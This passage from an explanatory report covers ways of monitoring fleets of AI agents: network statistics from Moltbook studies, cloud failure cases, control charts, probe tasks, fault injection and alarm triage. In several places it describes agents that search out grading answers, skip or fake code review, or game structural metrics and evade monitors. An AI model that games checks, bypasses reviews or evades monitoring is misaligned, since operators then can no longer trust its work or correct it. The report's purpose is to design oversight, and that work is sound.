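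Two larger studies also found little two-way conversation. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) analysed 14 days of activity and reported reciprocity of 1.09 percent. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covered 40 days and reported 3.3 percent. Both figures count each mutual pair twice, so the last column of this table shows the share of all pairs in contact that wrote in both directions.

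| Study | Comments | Depth of conversation | Pairs that wrote in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eziz | 223,317 | Average thread was 1.38 levels deep at its deepest point | 1.0% |
| Li | 447,043 | 93.8% of comments answered a post directly | 0.5% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 6.7 million | 85.6% of threads had no replies to comments | 1.7% |

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) described engagement on Moltbook as fast but shallow, with many duplicated texts. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared comment patterns among groups of three users and found mostly one-to-many communication on Moltbook and much more mutual exchange on Reddit.

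Researchers disagree about whether the agents form close-knit groups. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports high clustering, with averages of 0.61 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes clustering as relatively low. Different definitions of a link could explain the disagreement. If two agents count as linked whenever they comment on the same post, any post with three commenters creates a triangle, even if none of them replied to another. Clustering figures from two monitoring tools could differ for the same reason.

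*MoltGraph* also shows that activity counts can understate how much a network depends on a few members. The most active 1 percent of agents accounted for 29 percent of engagement. But the top 1 percent by betweenness, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others, accounted for 46 percent of total betweenness.

### Structure and totals on Moltbook

None of these studies set out to test whether Moltbook's structure changed while its totals stayed steady. The best evidence comes from Zerhoudi and colleagues, who used archived copies of Moltbook's instructions to date six changes and compared activity before and after each one. Three of them are especially relevant:

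| Change in 2026 | Figure that changed less | Figure that changed more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February: agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Median time to first comment: 36 to 51 seconds | Posts that received any comment: 90% to 32% |
| 8 February: new limits on agents' first 24 hours | Posts per new agent on its first day: 3.78 to 3.57 | All actions per new agent on its first day: 32.9 to 4.0 |
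| About 1 March: a new checklist | Threads in which the author commented: 13.1% to 12.7% | Posts per day: 33,900 to 17,600 |

The second row comes closest to showing a hidden structural change. Posts per new agent fell by only 6 percent, but other actions, such as comments, fell from about 29 to 0.4 per new agent. An operator who watched only posts would have seen little sign that most contact with other agents had disappeared, although a count of comments would have revealed it immediately.

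The new limits probably don't explain the whole drop, because they still allowed 20 comments, far more than new agents made afterwards. The week before the change also had unusually many comments, up to 2.2 million in one day, which would have raised the earlier average.

On 5 February, the median time to first comment rose by 15 seconds while most posts stopped receiving comments. As with Eziz's reply times, the median leaves out posts that nobody answered. The totals also changed, because agents began to write many more posts than the commenters could cover.

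In March, Moltbook told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and to give priority to replies on their own posts. The number of posts halved, but authors took part in their own threads about as rarely as before. A chart of total activity would have shown a major change even though this part of the structure had barely changed. The data cover only four days after the new instructions, so a slower effect could have appeared later.

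The shared checklist is also a common cause that a fleet operator should watch, because thousands of agents with different owners downloaded it and one edit could change all their behaviour within hours. The examples in the instructions may also have influenced where agents posted. Every sample post used the "general" community, and 63 percent of all posts ended up there, many of them automated cryptocurrency messages. General advice had much less effect than numbered steps. Agents rarely voted on comments when voting was only recommended, and the share of comments with upvotes rose slightly, from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, after voting was added to the checklist.

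Missing data can also look like a structural change. Eziz found no comments in the archive for 41.7 hours, although it recorded 38,166 posts in that time. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown that began at about the same time, which is hard to reconcile with so many new posts. Eziz could not tell whether agents had stopped commenting or the archive had stopped recording comments.

### Doubts about who was posting

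Some of the activity on Moltbook came from people. Li reports that a security flaw let anyone post as any agent, and that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one agent per owner among about 107,000 linked accounts on the social network X. They looked at a much smaller set of agents, and one person can have several X accounts, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

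Li measured how regularly agents posted to try to separate autonomous agents from those that people were directing. The measure was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the mean gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores close to 0, and one that posts in irregular bursts scores above 1. Of 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 percent scored above 1. Li interprets the first group as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

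The second interpretation is doubtful. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting indicates automation but points out that an autonomous agent can also be irregular, for instance when someone mentions it, its owner's laptop shuts down or it runs out of tokens. Data from Zerhoudi and colleagues support this objection. Of the 100 most active agents that were still running, 99 were irregular, yet many acted more than once a minute. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, too short for a human.

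Li's main check used the restart after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 88 percent were irregular, compared with 37 percent overall, which would make sense if people were actively running them. But elsewhere the paper reports a high share of regular agents after the restart and suggests that they needed no manual reconnection and returned first, which contradicts the first explanation.

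A few accounts could also distort the whole network. Li found that four accounts, probably under common control, wrote 32 percent of all comments in the early data and 0.5 percent afterwards. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Yet the way agents first made contact changed little. They did so through a new post in 86 percent of cases overall and 88 percent after the restart. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports one author with 6,384 posts in 15 days, but its researchers did not verify that every account belonged to an AI agent.

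These doubts affect explanations of the network more than measurements of it. The recorded links are real regardless of who created them, but a change in them could come from the agents, their owners or a handful of scripts.

### Gray failure

Cloud computing has a longer record of failures that monitors missed. In 2017, Peng Huang and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft, described a common type in *Gray Failure*. A component partly fails and disrupts the programs that depend on it, while the system's own monitor still reports it as healthy. They call this mismatch "differential observability".

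In one example from Microsoft's Azure storage service, a server was running out of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the software that distributed the work. That software kept sending data to the server until it crashed. The server restarted, received more data and crashed again. Eventually another monitor detected the repeated crashes and removed the server from service. Its work moved to the remaining servers, some of which filled up and failed in the same way, until the failure spread widely.

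The first monitor was wrong because it relied on a faulty report of free space. Trying to store a file could have revealed the problem. Similarly, if a review agent approved every change without reading it, only the agents or customers who used the faulty changes would notice.

A single gray failure can do more harm in a large system. Suppose that one of the example company's 200 agents silently damages whatever it handles, and that each customer request passes through 50 randomly chosen agents. The chance that a request passes through the bad agent at least once is 1 − (199/200)⁵⁰, or 22 percent. A dashboard that counted working agents would still show 99.5 percent healthy.

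The comparison between agents and cloud services has limits because people may disagree about whether an agent's work is good, while a storage server either returns the right data or doesn't. Users also usually notice quickly when a cloud service fails, but a customer may not discover an agent's faulty code for months.

### Metastable failure

A system can also be healthy by every ordinary measure and yet unable to recover from a brief shock. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Nathan Bronson and colleagues describe how a temporary problem pushes such a system into overload and a feedback loop keeps it there after the problem has gone.

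Repeated requests are a common cause of overloads that continue after the original fault is fixed. Suppose a database can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If a program gets no answer within a second, it sends its request once more. A ten-second network fault makes every program repeat its requests, so the database receives 1,400 a second. It can't keep up, more requests time out, and the repeats continue after the network has recovered. The overload ends only if original requests fall below 500 a second or someone stops the repeats.

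At 400 requests a second, the same database would recover by itself, because it would receive only 800 a second even with repeats. Before the fault, however, both versions answer every request promptly, so their success rates and response times are the same, just as measles case counts are the same in clustered and unclustered populations before the virus arrives.

Amazon's database service DynamoDB failed on 20 September 2015. Its storage servers regularly requested their data assignments from an internal directory. A new feature that had become popular over the previous months made some of the directory's responses much larger, and preparing them took almost as long as the servers' time limit allowed. Amazon acknowledged in its public account of the incident that it had not monitored the size of these responses in enough detail.

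Early that morning, a short network disruption caused many servers to request their lists from the directory at once. The directory took too long to respond, so the servers stopped serving customers and retried. The retries kept the directory overloaded and delayed its responses to other servers, which then stopped serving customers too. About 55 percent of customers' requests failed. Engineers couldn't add capacity at first because the directory was too overloaded to process their commands. They had to pause requests to it before they could repair the service, and the disruption lasted nearly five hours.

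The useful warning sign was the growing size of the directory's responses, which an average of customer errors would not have shown. Agent fleets could develop similar loops if agents resend tasks whenever a partner is slow, though this is an analogy, not an observed result. Automatic repairs could add another loop, as they did in the Azure example. Hochstein compares AI agents that respond to operational alarms to an automated control system and stresses that these agents are themselves extremely complex software.

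### What AWS and NIST recommend

Some official guidance now asks operators to monitor interactions as well as individual agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* warns against relying only on infrastructure figures such as processor and memory use. It recommends tracking message rates between agents, how often each workflow runs, response times, error rates for each pair of agents, and changes in which agents are connected. It advises operators to record normal values first, then set alerts for unusual ones and document how staff should investigate them.

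AWS also recommends comparing observed connections with a documented map of which agents are allowed to communicate. This comparison could detect the bypassed review at the example company without any statistics, but only if the company had first written down that coding agents must not send changes directly to release agents.

Error rates for each pair of agents would be less practical. If the company's 1,000 daily requests produced 50,000 messages, each of the 39,800 possible connections would average about 1.3 messages a day, far too few to estimate an error rate. Combining agents into groups would give each of the 64 block rates an average of about 780 messages a day.

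AWS suggests that falling quality scores can give warning of a coordination problem before it becomes visible. The problem could also become visible first, since the bypassed review barely moved the example company's average quality score. AWS offers no test results for its advice and doesn't say how long the baseline period should be or how many false alarms to expect.

The American standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which Shapira and colleagues describe as prioritising agents' identity, authorisation and security. Reliable identities would make an interaction network easier to map, since two agents could no longer appear under one name. But an agent with a verified identity and the right permissions could still skip a review, so an operator would also need to monitor the route each change takes.

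## Monitoring designs and the changes each would catch

AWS recommends tracking message rates and connections, but neither would change if all the review agents began to miss the same faults. Other monitoring designs would catch that problem but miss other changes, so an operator has to combine several designs.

In the table below, block-rate charts include the spread charts, and response-based maps are those built from agents' answers. Correlation charts track how often agents fail on the same task. Probe tasks have a known right answer or route, and the operator mixes them in with real work. Sampled transcripts are the full records of randomly chosen tasks, which a person or an AI model reads.

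The main basis for each entry is in brackets: a calculation or proof ("maths"), simulated data, another field, or experiments with AI agents. "Late" means the design could show the change only after it had affected the agents' answers.

| Design | Rewiring | Concentration on one agent | Merger or split | Bypassed check | Growing correlation | Shift of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate metrics | No (maths) | No (maths) | No (simulation) | No (maths) | Partly (maths) | No (maths) |
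| Stratified metrics | Partly (maths) | Yes (maths) | No (maths) | Yes (maths) | No (maths) | Yes (other field) |
| Block-rate charts | Yes, between groups (simulation) | Yes (simulation) | Merger quickly, split slowly (simulation) | Yes (simulation) | No (maths) | Partly (maths) |
| Correlation charts | No (maths) | No (maths) | No (maths) | No (maths) | Slowly (simulation) | No (maths) |
| Response-based maps | Late (AI agents) | No (maths) | Late (AI agents) | No (maths) | Partly (maths) | Late (AI agents) |
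| Probe tasks | Yes, on tested routes (AI agents) | Yes (maths) | Partly (maths) | Yes (maths) | Yes (AI agents) | Yes (maths) |
| Sampled transcripts | Partly (AI agents) | Yes (maths) | Partly (maths) | Partly (AI agents) | No (maths) | Yes (other field) |

Only seven of the 42 entries are based on experiments with AI agents. A calculation can prove that a metric will miss a change, but a "yes" based on a calculation still assumes a complete log and a change large enough to stand out from normal variation.

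Some entries also depend on the details of the change. Message totals for each group would show the coding agents' questions moving from the research agents to the support agents, but not a rewiring that leaves every group's totals the same. A block rate stays the same when links move within a group, as in the example of the two triangles and the ring. A small sample of transcripts can reveal concentration, since a review agent that handled 60 percent of changes would appear in about 12 of 20 random transcripts.

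The example company could use block-rate charts for the network, success rates for each type of task, and a few probe tasks every day. It could read transcripts mainly to investigate alarms. Response-based maps would probably cost too much, since each check would need half a million answers.

### A log that includes files

All the charts can use one log. Each entry needs a sender, a receiver, a time and a type, such as a question, a review request or an approval. A task number lets an engineer reassemble the entries for one request. Like Destefanis and Aste, the company should treat shared files as nodes, so that a file can be a sender or a receiver. One code change might produce these entries:

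| Time | Sender | Receiver | Type | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | coding-07 | file 881 | write | 5512 |
| 10:03 | coding-07 | review-03 | review request | 5512 |
| 10:05 | file 881 | review-03 | read | 5512 |
| 10:09 | review-03 | release-11 | approval | 5512 |

If coding-07 had skipped review, the log would show a message from coding-07 to release-11 and no approval. If review-03 had approved the change without opening the file, the third entry would be missing. An agent that opened the file through a shell command would leave the same gap, so a missing entry is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove carelessness. To calculate the block rates, the company could count each read as a contact between the file's last writer and its reader.

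The log should keep the direction of every message, even if some charts ignore it. Woodall and colleagues point out that without direction, nobody can study how contacts spread through a network. At 50,000 messages a day and 200 bytes per entry, a year's log would take up less than 4 gigabytes, so the company could cheaply keep everything and test later for changes that nobody had anticipated.

### False alarms from 44 charts

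The method of Wilson and colleagues would give the example company 44 charts, 36 for block rates and 8 for spread. With 3σ limits, each reading has a 0.0027 chance of a false alarm. If the company takes readings every hour and the charts vary independently, it can expect

44 × 0.0027 = 0.119 false alarms an hour

or one about every 8 hours. In practice, a busy hour would raise many block rates at once, so false alarms would often come in clusters.

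With 44 readings an hour, a target of one false alarm a month (720 hours) allows each reading a false-alarm chance of only 1/(44 × 720), or about 1 in 32,000. For normally distributed values, this requires limits of 4.16σ.

False alarms add up across many charts, even if each chart rarely produces one. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes charts of deaths for 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at 135 English hospital trusts, a total of 16,470 combinations. Each combination had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per year, so chance alone could have produced up to 17 alerts a year, and 19 percent of all the alerts over three years.

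Wider limits delay the detection of real changes. The table shows the average delay after a lasting shift in one block rate. The last column is for a CUSUM chart whose limit is set to give false alarms as rarely as the 4.16σ chart.

| Size of shift | Shewhart, 3σ limits | Shewhart, 4.16σ limits | CUSUM, same false-alarm rate as 4.16σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 44 hours | 53 days | 19 hours |
| 2σ | 6 hours | 65 hours | 7 hours |
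| 3σ | 2 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 4σ | 1.2 hours | 2.3 hours | 3 hours |

At 50,000 messages a day, an average block rate is about 58 messages an hour, with a standard deviation of about 7.6, so a 1σ shift is a change of about 13 percent. A Shewhart chart with the wider limits would take nearly two months to detect that shift, but a CUSUM would take less than a day.

What a chart counts can matter more than the type of chart. Suppose a third of the company's roughly 42 hourly code changes start to skip review, adding about 13 messages an hour between the coding and release agents. If those groups already exchanged 58 messages an hour, a Shewhart chart of all their messages with 4.16σ limits would take two or three days to signal. If the chart counted only code changes sent directly to release, the count would rise from about 1 an hour to 14, and the chart would almost certainly signal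 within the first hour.

As another way to handle many charts, Woodall and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of signals that are false. This suits large networks in which something real is nearly always changing. When nothing has changed, every signal is false, so a false discovery rate of 10 percent would mean a false alarm in one hour out of ten.

### Pairing a fixed and a moving baseline

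A moving baseline eventually absorbs any lasting change, so the chart stops signalling it. A fixed baseline avoids this but keeps signalling after harmless changes, so the company can use both. Suppose the share of its code changes that are reviewed falls by one percentage point a month, with a daily standard deviation of 0.4 points. A chart with a fixed baseline would typically signal after about three weeks. With a 60-day moving baseline, the limits would follow the decline, and the chart would signal on about 0.3 percent of days, roughly as often as if nothing had changed.

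Helm and colleagues showed the same weakness with simulated agents. One of five agents began to answer the others' questions with a fixed, useless phrase, at a rate that rose to 75 percent. When the rate reached that level within 10 steps, a chart with a moving baseline signalled clearly. When the rise took 800 steps, the plotted number stayed mostly within the chart's limits, although the other agents' accuracy declined and stayed lower.

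Woodall and colleagues suggest that leaving the most recent data out of a moving baseline might improve it. In the example of the falling review share, a 60-day baseline that ended 30 days ago would raise the daily chance of a signal from 0.3 percent to about 40 percent once the decline had lasted three months. A sudden change would also stay visible at full strength for 30 days. But harmless changes would also cause alarms for longer.

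Comparing the fixed-baseline and moving-baseline charts helps to date a change. If both signal, the change is probably recent. If only the fixed baseline signals, the change was gradual or happened a while ago. If only the moving baseline signals, the fleet may have returned to its original state. Running both on all 44 hourly statistics would double the number of charts, but the limits would only need to widen from 4.16σ to 4.32σ to keep false alarms at one a month. The company should re-estimate the fixed baseline only after a named person has examined the new state and approved it.

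### Probe tasks

Some changes don't show in any record of ordinary work. If all the review agents begin to miss the same faults, the log looks the same as before, and nobody knows which faults they missed. A probe task exposes such misses because the operator already knows the right answer.

To measure the correlation between two review agents' misses, the company could put a known fault into a code change and have each agent review the change separately. In the earlier example of two reviewers, a correlation of 0.5 raised the share of faults that both missed from 6 to 16 percent. If the company ran 60 of these tests a week and raised an alarm at eight or more joint misses, the alarm would go off in about three weeks out of four at the 16 percent rate, and in about 3 percent of weeks at the 6 percent rate. The faults have to be about equally difficult from week to week, because a harder set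 would look like growing correlation.

Probes can also test whether tasks follow the expected route. If a third of code changes skip review, ten probes have a 98 percent chance of revealing at least one bypass. If only 1 percent skip it, the company would need about 300 probes for a 95 percent chance. But a complete log already records the route of every real change, so route probes are most useful for rare kinds of task and for contacts that the log might miss.

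A third use is to measure latent risk. In a copy of the fleet that serves no customers, the company could give one agent a wrong price and count how many others pick it up. This test would distinguish the two triangles from the ring before a real mistake spread.

The agents in Destefanis and Aste's experiment searched for grading material unprompted, so the company should make sure its own agents can't recognise the probes or find the answers. It should keep the answers on a system the agents can't reach, make the probes look like ordinary requests, and replace them regularly.

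### Testing the monitor with introduced changes

An operator can't learn from published comparisons which monitor will work best on a particular fleet. *Detection and localization of change points in temporal networks* (De Ridder, Vandermarliere and Ryckebusch, 2016) compared five techniques and found that none consistently beat the others on real networks. The operator can instead deliberately make a harmless change and see whether the monitor detects it.

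Fault injection is the deliberate introduction of problems into a system. *Fault Injection Analytics* (2020) describes how to score a detector in a cloud system by its hit rate, the share of abnormal events it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of normal events it flags. The experiments produced 2,538 records of the system running with faults. The researchers trained the detector on 50 fault-free records for each type of workload, then collected 500 more to learn which differences arise without any fault. Those extra records are as important as the faults, because a detector that flagged every event would have a perfect hit rate.

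Madabhushi, Kurup and colleagues (2026), in *From Load Tests to Live Streams*, tested a structural monitor on Amazon's Prime Video, which runs on more than 200 separate software services. The monitor summarises each service's place in the network of calls as a list of 16 numbers and flags a service when its list differs too much from a reference. They artificially increased the traffic on links between five services. Of the services the monitor flagged, 96 percent belonged to the altered links, but it flagged only 58 percent of the services it should have. The 58 percent may be too pessimistic, since they counted the services at both ends of every altered link as abnormal.

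The monitor's false-positive rate was 0.08 percent. At that rate, checking 200 services every minute would produce a false alarm about every six minutes. The monitor identified every service named in two of three incident reports but missed the only one named in the third, where the problem had spread to a service outside the affected chain of calls. These services aren't AI agents, but the test shows how an operator can measure a structural monitor's performance in a working system.

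For a live test, the example company could send a quarter of the messages between its coding and research agents to the support agents instead, provided the support agents can answer the questions. This would shift an average block rate by about 1.9σ, and the CUSUM should signal after about seven hours. The staff who handle alarms shouldn't know the date of the test. A bypassed review is too risky for a live test, so the company should introduce it only in a copy of the traces or a separate test fleet. Reid and colleagues recommend similar stages for risk testing in general, gradually increasing exposure to possible harm.

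The number of tests limits how precisely the company can estimate the monitor's detection rate. If the monitor detects 8 of 10 introduced changes, its true detection rate could be from 44 to 97 percent. If it detects 40 of 50, the range is 66 to 90 percent. A few live tests can check that the whole procedure works, while tests on copied traces provide the larger sample needed to estimate the rate.

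Engineers also have to keep the faults they introduce for testing from being mistaken for real ones. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that labels each introduced fault in the trace with its type and an identifier. The tool in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) introduces no faults by default, marks any it does introduce, and comes with instructions to use it only before deployment. But the labels must not reach the monitor, or it could pass the test by detecting the labels instead of the faults.

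### Are good outputs enough?

One argument for monitoring only outputs is that customers care about results, so a company should measure results well and let its agents organise themselves. Destefanis and Aste's experiment gives this argument some support, since network structure explained little of the variation in outcomes. Checking outputs may be enough if mistakes do little damage, are easy to reverse and appear quickly.

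Zhou, Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence against the sceptic in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). They ran teams of AI agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks and removed, delayed or altered some of the messages. In one type of team, all information passed along a single chain. In another, a supervisor delegated the work and received the results. A third type used the single chain but added a direct path from the agent that did the work to the agent that made the final decision.

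With message faults, the teams with the extra path succeeded 53.0 percent of the time, versus 3.3 percent for the chain and 3.2 percent for the supervisor. The gap remained when Zhou and colleagues looked only at tasks that a team had completed with its messages intact, so harder tasks don't explain it. On those tasks, faults made the chain and supervisor teams fail about 97 percent of the time, and the teams with the extra path 37 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the model. An operator who saw only the successful runs without faults would not have known how differently the teams would handle faults. Structure also mattered more than the choice of model. Switching to the team with the extra path fixed 19 to 27 percent of failed runs, while switching models fixed less than 5 percent.

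The size of the advantage depends on the set-up, because the faults did not affect the extra path. When the same fault reached every path, the agents could not recover the missing information. Some runs with correct final answers also counted as failures because evidence was missing.

Outputs can also be hard to judge at the time. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate sign of a problem. The share rose to 76.2 percent when a message arrived with part of its content missing, because the receiving agent could still read it and carried on. Zhou and colleagues knew these runs had failed because they had a way to grade every task. A company without known answers might count many of them as successes.

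### Harmless changes and metrics that become targets

Most structural changes are probably harmless. Agents learn, engineers update software, and customers send different requests. Prime Video's monitor flagged one service because it was redirecting viewers to the homepage after a live event, as intended. If Helm and colleagues' conjecture about the limits of monitors is right, better statistics won't stop monitors from flagging harmless changes.

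An alarm should therefore start an investigation instead of automatically stopping the agents. Even a harmless change may be worth knowing about because it can invalidate another safeguard. For example, if the research agents reorganise into specialists, a rule that two of them must check each fact may no longer provide two informed opinions.

Structural metrics can also lose their value once people or agents optimize for them. Suppose the company rewards its coding agents for a high share of reviewed changes. The agents could send every change to review and release it without waiting for the result. The block rate between coding and review would look perfect, but the check would have no effect. The same could happen without any intent to deceive if engineers kept adjusting the agents' prompts until the chart looked good.

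The company can reduce this risk by hiding the charts and their limits from the agents and by not using them as rewards. It should also combine measures that fail in different ways. Hafez and colleagues note that rule-based monitors miss changes that no rule covers, while monitors that learn from past behaviour miss drift outside the conditions they learned from. Similarly, Helm and colleagues note that a change gradual enough to evade a Shewhart chart with a moving baseline won't necessarily evade a CUSUM. An agent that knew about every measure might still evade them all, which is a reason to vary the probes and choose transcripts at random.

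### Alarm fatigue

People stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data* describes a system that searched American emergency calls for signs of contaminated water. The system produced 85 alarms, about five a month, and all were false. Public health officials considered this too many, so the designers looked for another rule to filter them. The example company's 44 charts would produce about 86 false alarms a month with 3σ limits.

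The limits determine whether alarms are worth investigating. Suppose an important change happens every two months and the charts detect four out of five. About 29 percent of alarms would be real with the wider limits, which give one false alarm a month, compared with less than half a percent with the narrower limits, which give 86. The wider limits take longer to detect a change, but a CUSUM would avoid most of the extra delay.

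Health agencies have kept monitoring systems running even when very few alarms were real, but only with a lot of work. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) studied England's system for detecting outbreaks from records such as calls to medical helplines. The system checks more than 12,000 data series a day and produces about 100 alarms. One alarm in a thousand leads to a public health alert, and another six in a thousand lead to further monitoring.

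By contrast, *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* found that 946 of 1,969 respiratory illness alerts in Ontario (48 percent) led to some action. The Ontario figure counts any public health action, while the English figure includes only alarms that an epidemiologist judged important enough for an alert. A company that wants to know whether its alarms are useful should decide beforehand what counts as useful.

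### From an alarm to a decision

England sorts its 100 daily alarms in two stages. An analyst first scores each alarm from 0 to 3 on each of four questions: how large it is, whether it repeats a recent one, whether it appears in several surveillance systems, and whether it runs against the national trend. Alarms with a high total normally go to a consultant epidemiologist, who looks at the season, the location, the patients' ages and the severity of illness. The outcome is an alert, continued monitoring or no action.

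The example company could score its alarms on similar questions, such as whether several charts signal at once and whether the change runs against the trend in the rest of the fleet. For alarms that score highly, an engineer could then take these steps:

1. Check that the log is complete, then look for a planned change at the same time, such as a model update, an edited prompt or new agents.
2. Compare the affected rate across task types, times of day and model versions.
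3. Read transcripts of the same type of task from before and after the change.
4. Restore the old structure, approve the new one and re-estimate the fixed baseline, or keep watching until a set date.

When a monitor flags a structural change, it helps to check first for planned changes. Prime Video's monitor, for example, found a lasting shift in one service's position in the network. The service's team confirmed that it had released new code that day, which had changed the proportions of the service's traffic. Even when the dates match, the engineer should check that the release explains the whole change, because an update meant to speed up coding agents might also have caused them to skip review.

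Comparing proportions can narrow the search. Madabhushi and colleagues divided the traffic a service sent along each link by all the traffic it received. Three services called one flagged service. For two of them, this ratio normally varied by 2 to 4 percent, but during the anomaly it differed by 33 and 116 percent. The equivalent for the example company would be review requests per code change. If that ratio has fallen only for small corrections, the engineer knows to read the transcripts for those corrections.

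The transcripts alone may not be enough to identify a fault. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, introduced ten types of fault into five systems of AI agents and asked language models to identify each fault from the record of one run. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right type first in 24.8 percent of cases. Its top three guesses included the right type in 24 of 25 cases when a tool had failed with an error message, 10 of 25 when a task had gone to the wrong agent, and 1 of 25 when a safety check had wrongly recorded a pass.

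When given a normal run of the same task for comparison, a smaller model detected oversized responses more often, by 55 percentage points, but it got no better at detecting the false pass. A false pass looks the same as a real one to a reader who doesn't know that the request should have failed. These models weren't specially trained to detect faults, so others may do better, but anyone who reads the company's transcripts will need both the written rules for review and a normal run for comparison.

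AWS also advises operators to decide in advance who takes over when an alarm is serious. The company should record the outcome of every alarm. After a year, it would know which charts had led to useful discoveries and which it could remove.
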